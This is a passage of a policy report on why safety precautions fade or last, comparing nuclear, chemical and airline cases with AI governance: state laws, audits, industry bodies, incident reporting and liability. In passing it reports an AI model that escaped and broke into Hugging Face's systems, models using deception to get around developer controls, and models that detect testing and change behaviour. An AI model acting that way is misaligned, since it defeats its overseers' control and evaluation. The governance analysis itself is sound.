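| Generator reviews | A doubling of failures by 2003 | Visiting review teams | Utilities | INPO suspended them after improvement and resumed monitoring in 2016 | Spike and decay, following a measured trend |
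| Responsible Care | Bhopal, 1984 | Common codes | Chemical companies | The codes lasted, but members' pollution fell no faster than other companies' | Ratchet on paper |
| Airline error reports | No single crash | Confidential reporting | Airlines, unions and the regulator | Still active in 2025 | Other causes |
| Written AI pledges | Warnings and new capabilities, 2023 | Promises to pause or to fund safety research | AI developers | Companies weakened several and never met others | Other causes, mainly competition |
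| Anthropic's weapons safeguards | Test results, 2025 | Classifiers that block dangerous requests | Anthropic and some legitimate scientists | Still in force | Other causes: a capability threshold |
| Bing chat limit | Disturbing conversations, 2023 | A cap on conversation length | Microsoft and its users | Five sixths of its strictness had gone by June | Spike and decay |
| ChatGPT limits for teenagers | A suicide and lawsuits, 2025 | Age checks, alerts, blocked topics | OpenAI and young users | OpenAI added to them for 14 months | Ratchet so far |
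| Grok image limits | Sexualised images of real people, 2026 | A ban on some edits | xAI and its users | Unknown | Unclear |
| Training pauses | Break-ins and a capability finding, 2026 | Stopped training | OpenAI and Anthropic | Ended within weeks | Spike and decay, by design |
| OpenAI's training controls | The same events | Isolation, a stop system, reviews | OpenAI | No major one withdrawn by early December | Ratchet so far |

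The precautions that faded were usually ones that the people or company responsible could drop without asking anyone. Homeowners let insurance policies lapse, for example, and Microsoft changed a number. Precautions lasted when someone outside the company, such as another utility, an insurer or a court, would have noticed if they were dropped and could have acted against the company. But American nuclear power had almost every stabilising feature and most of the other cases had hardly any, so the comparison cannot show which feature mattered most.

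In the illustrative model, a precaution that would otherwise last 12 months lasts 18 if its cost halves, 24 if perceived risk fades half as fast, and only six if rivals' undercutting doubles its cost.

### Laws that bind companies to their own policies

Until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, an American AI developer could abandon its own safety policy without breaking any law written for AI. The act covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. Every three months they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's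 *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why California lets companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, while officials check it. Companies have most of the expertise, and legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed.

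The nuclear operators had binding rules and a regulator to enforce them, but no law made the chemical industry's code binding. Under a law like SB 53, a company faces a penalty for dropping a safeguard even after the fear that followed an incident has passed, and rivals with the same duty gain less by undercutting companies that keep their safeguards.

SB 53's fines are small, however. They are capped at $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in within 18 hours. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they meet the Act's requirements by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but the requirements themselves are mandatory.

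SB 53 also lets each company decide how much precaution to take. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law therefore makes it risky for a company to break its policy quietly but does little to stop it from weakening that policy openly.

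OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one the company had removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The European code names manipulation as a risk that companies must assess, so regulation seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had dropped. But the Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI can probably weaken those as freely as before.

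New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new $55 million university centre will evaluate advanced models and help review companies' frameworks. Permanent staff may matter more than the fines, because their work continues after executives and voters stop worrying.

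Legal backstops can weaken too, as the NRC's planned cuts to nuclear inspections show. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The Trump administration wants a single federal law in place of differing state rules. SB 53 allows something similar for incident reports, since the state may accept a federal standard that is equivalent or stricter (CounselStack). A weaker federal law that overrode the states would remove the backstop.

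### Outside checks

The cases differed in how much outsiders checked safety practices. Quality routines at drug factories slipped until the next inspection. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has been visiting nuclear plants for more than four decades. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, relied on members' own reports until 2005. Nobody outside Microsoft could test whether longer Bing conversations were safe.

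Checks on fixed dates happen whether or not anyone is alarmed, so they limit how far attention to safety can fade. If attention halves every six months, only a quarter of it is left by the time of a yearly check, compared with about 70% when checks happen every three months. Frequent light checks may therefore achieve more than rare thorough ones, provided that someone other than the company does them. California and New York require quarterly summaries, but these come from the developers themselves.

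Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Under a law that its governor signed in July 2026, auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The full report will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the public will see a redacted summary. The audits start in January 2028. Until then, outside checks in the United States depend mainly on the non-binding White House accord and on agreements that companies can decline to renew with evaluators such as METR.

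An inspector also needs someone who can act on the findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and described voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest design. The Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI rated "strong" for accountability, because the agency sees the evidence, questions it in public and can withdraw a product. These are one researcher's ratings. Rost also points out that recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a difficulty that drug inspectors do not have. Auditors can still confirm that a company ran its tests, but it is harder to confirm that the model will behave the same way in use.

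### Peer bodies

INPO had effective sanctions and Responsible Care hardly any. The three AI bodies that most resemble them are closer to Responsible Care:

| Body | Members | What it does | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it; Amazon and Meta joined later | Shares information and research | No known sanctions |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, July 2026 | More than 120 organisations by August, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike | Builds open security tools and is drafting a scheme for sharing incidents | The scheme avoids enforcement |
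| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Would set standards and accredit auditors | Undecided as of September |

The Frontier Model Forum's members cooperate when their interests coincide. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who train cheaper models on the output of American ones. This cooperation protects their revenue, so it is little evidence of whether they would restrain one another.

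The Open Secure AI Alliance has a wider membership, but it did not include Google, Anthropic or OpenAI at its launch. Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major developers needed to take part and that the industry needed agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions (*NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

The planned standards authority comes closest to INPO. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the authority with Google and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it is modelled on the regulator that American brokers run for themselves. That regulator can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. The companies plan to launch theirs without government oversight, according to The Information's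 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, so it would lack the supervision that gives the brokers' regulator much of its force.

The companies had first wanted the government to have a role. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* reports that the White House considered a joint body and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The new body would write rules for reporting incidents and define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary pledges. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta and developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, and that Zuckerberg argues each company should answer for its own products.

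Peer sanctions reduce the gain from undercutting, but only among members. If Meta stayed out, the members would still lose customers to it and have a reason to loosen the standards. Regular meetings between executives may also make perceived risk fade more slowly.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Frequent reports of small failures can keep perceived risk from falling between disasters, as they may have done for airlines. AI companies mostly investigated their failures in private until July 2026.

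Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. They found that a reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore handed its confidential reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. Regulators may also avoid collecting reports that would make their own work look bad.

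No single party sees every incident, so the number of reporting channels matters as well. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the aviation authority's systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Having several channels would also help with AI. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI knew that its model had escaped.

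| Scheme | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency office |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical incidents | 72 hours, or 24 | New office in the financial regulator |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Critical incidents | 72 hours, or 24 | Emergency agency and attorney general |
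| SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft | Unauthorised access to others' systems, leaks, some near misses | Four business days, with an update on repairs within 90 days | SAFE, in confidence, and the organisations affected |

The state laws are designed mainly for accountability and set a high bar for reporting. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI would have had to report it could depend on whether the model's conduct counted as deception. Ziosi says California still has work to do, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

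The SAFE proposal fits that break-in much better. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case in which an AI system enters a third party's systems without permission, even if the model treated the environment as simulated. They would also preserve the model's instructions and actions, which a vice president at Nvidia compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. The group would look for recurring failures and recommend common controls. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents this as learning rather than blame. But SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose, while the airlines' scheme offers some, and the companies with the most serious known break-outs were not among the alliance's founders.

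Combining mandatory and voluntary reporting might work better. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to require reports of deaths and disrupted infrastructure but leave reports of near misses voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub that would also accept reports of hazards, such as a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

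Such a hub could easily receive more reports than it can handle. OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in the autumn of 2026, many of them in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Sharing the lessons is also difficult, because California's public incident reports must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. This may include the technical details other developers would need to prevent the same escape.

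Employees can also raise safety concerns. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which staff are protected.

### Triggers set in advance

A capability threshold or a date can trigger a precaution even when nobody is frightened, so the decision doesn't depend on perceived risk. INPO visits a plant because two years have passed since its last visit. Anthropic built its weapons safeguards because of test results, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra partly because of a rule it had written 16 months earlier. Flood insurance and the Bing limit had no such trigger to restore them once people lost interest.

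Under the state laws, whether a company must comply depends on computing power and revenue, and covered companies must publish a report on each new model before or at release. Computing power and revenue are crude measures of danger, since a capable model that needed less computing power would escape the rules, but a company can hardly argue about them or about a release date.

A capability threshold that requires a company to stop when a test shows danger gives it a reason to run fewer tests or to read an ambiguous result favourably. Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic's old policy created this incentive. Reporting deadlines can have a similar effect. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident occurred, which could reward a slow investigation. The law partly addresses this by also starting the clock when a company has reasonable grounds to believe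 that one occurred, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

The best reply to this objection is to separate the measurement from the penalty. An outside evaluator who chooses and runs the tests has less to lose from a bad result. A developer could also be required to file a safety report every quarter whatever its tests show, so that finding a danger adds fewer new burdens. Neither change removes the incentive entirely, because the most serious consequence for the developer, a delay, still depends on the result.

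### Safeguards as the default

Homeowners had to renew their flood insurance every year, so they could drop it after any year without a flood. A precaution lasts longer when no one has to decide to keep it, as with OpenAI's isolated training clusters.

Such defaults make a precaution easier to continue. But the Bing limit was also a default, and Microsoft could change it in minutes, so a default helps only if reversing it takes effort or needs somebody else's approval. No AI law yet requires such a safeguard, though Infobae reports that New York's governor is considering an emergency shut-off that would isolate or stop an advanced model acting out of control.

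SAFE could make defaults cheaper for smaller companies. The draft describes ready-made tests, security settings and detection rules that any organisation could install, which would spread the cost across the industry.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes taking a precaution cheaper relative to going without it, because developers bear more of the harm they cause. Long-running lawsuits also make perceived risk fade more slowly, which may have happened in the case of OpenAI's protections for teenagers.

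Voluntary practices can become part of the legal standard. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and common practice in the industry is evidence of that. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a safeguard most developers adopt can therefore be used against one that drops it. This would make safeguards harder to drop, even without a new statute. But the standard may also fall if all the developers relax together, and a cautious lawyer may advise against promising anything.

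INPO's scores link nuclear operators' insurance premiums to their safety records, but nothing yet does this for AI developers. Insurers would struggle to set a price with so little data. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurers as one possible use of incident reports.

### Agreements to slow down together

AI developers face much stronger competition than the utilities that founded INPO did, and no binding agreement limits it. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier wanted tools that would make such an agreement possible, and Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the White House accord sets no limit on speed.

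Such an agreement would directly reduce the gain from undercutting. It would also require prompt information about what rivals are doing, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. The quarterly summaries under the state laws go to officials, not rivals, so they do little to reassure a competitor.

### When weak rules reduce safety

A poorly aimed law can leave products less safe than no law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for medical screening. In the paper's simplest example, the developer first raises safety from zero to β₀, at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals β₁. The table shows the results if the two firms split revenue equally.

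| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer gains by contributing something too. Once the law forces the specialist to reach 0.38 alone, the developer can contribute nothing and still collect half the revenue. Safety then falls by almost a quarter, from the unregulated level of 0.5 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum of this kind backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. A minimum above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

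In the example, setting minimum safety levels for both firms doubles safety and raises both firms' profits. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by cutting back after the developer had paid for its share. Companies may therefore want rules that bind them to a commitment. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* describes Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 before it became law. The wish for such a commitment may be part of the reason for that endorsement, although a company with strict safeguards also benefits when the law burdens its rivals.

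The laws in California, New York and Illinois bind the developers of the largest AI models, so they are not the kind that backfires in this model. Rules that applied only to businesses using AI would be more worrying. The model assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that safety is a single known number, and it leaves out accidents and rival developers. It shows that a law could backfire, but not how often real laws would.

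### Steady and wrong

A practice can last for years without reducing the risk it was meant to reduce. INPO's regular visits missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and the chemical codes lasted through the decade when members cleaned up no faster than other companies. Wildeford's example of excessive precaution is an American law whose full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and delay clean energy projects. AI safeguards could go out of date faster than any of these, because each new model can make last year's tests too easy.

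One way to keep practices steady is to require checks but leave their content open. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework but does not prescribe any particular test. INPO likewise started and stopped its generator reviews in response to a measured trend. Incident reports can show which safeguards failed, so that a company can replace those and keep the rest.

But a yearly review is also a chance to weaken the policy, as a renewal date was for homeowners. Published reasons help outsiders tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Critics could dispute the reason Anthropic gave for making its tests less frequent. xAI gave no reason for dropping its promise of outside tests, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the old promise was a mistake.
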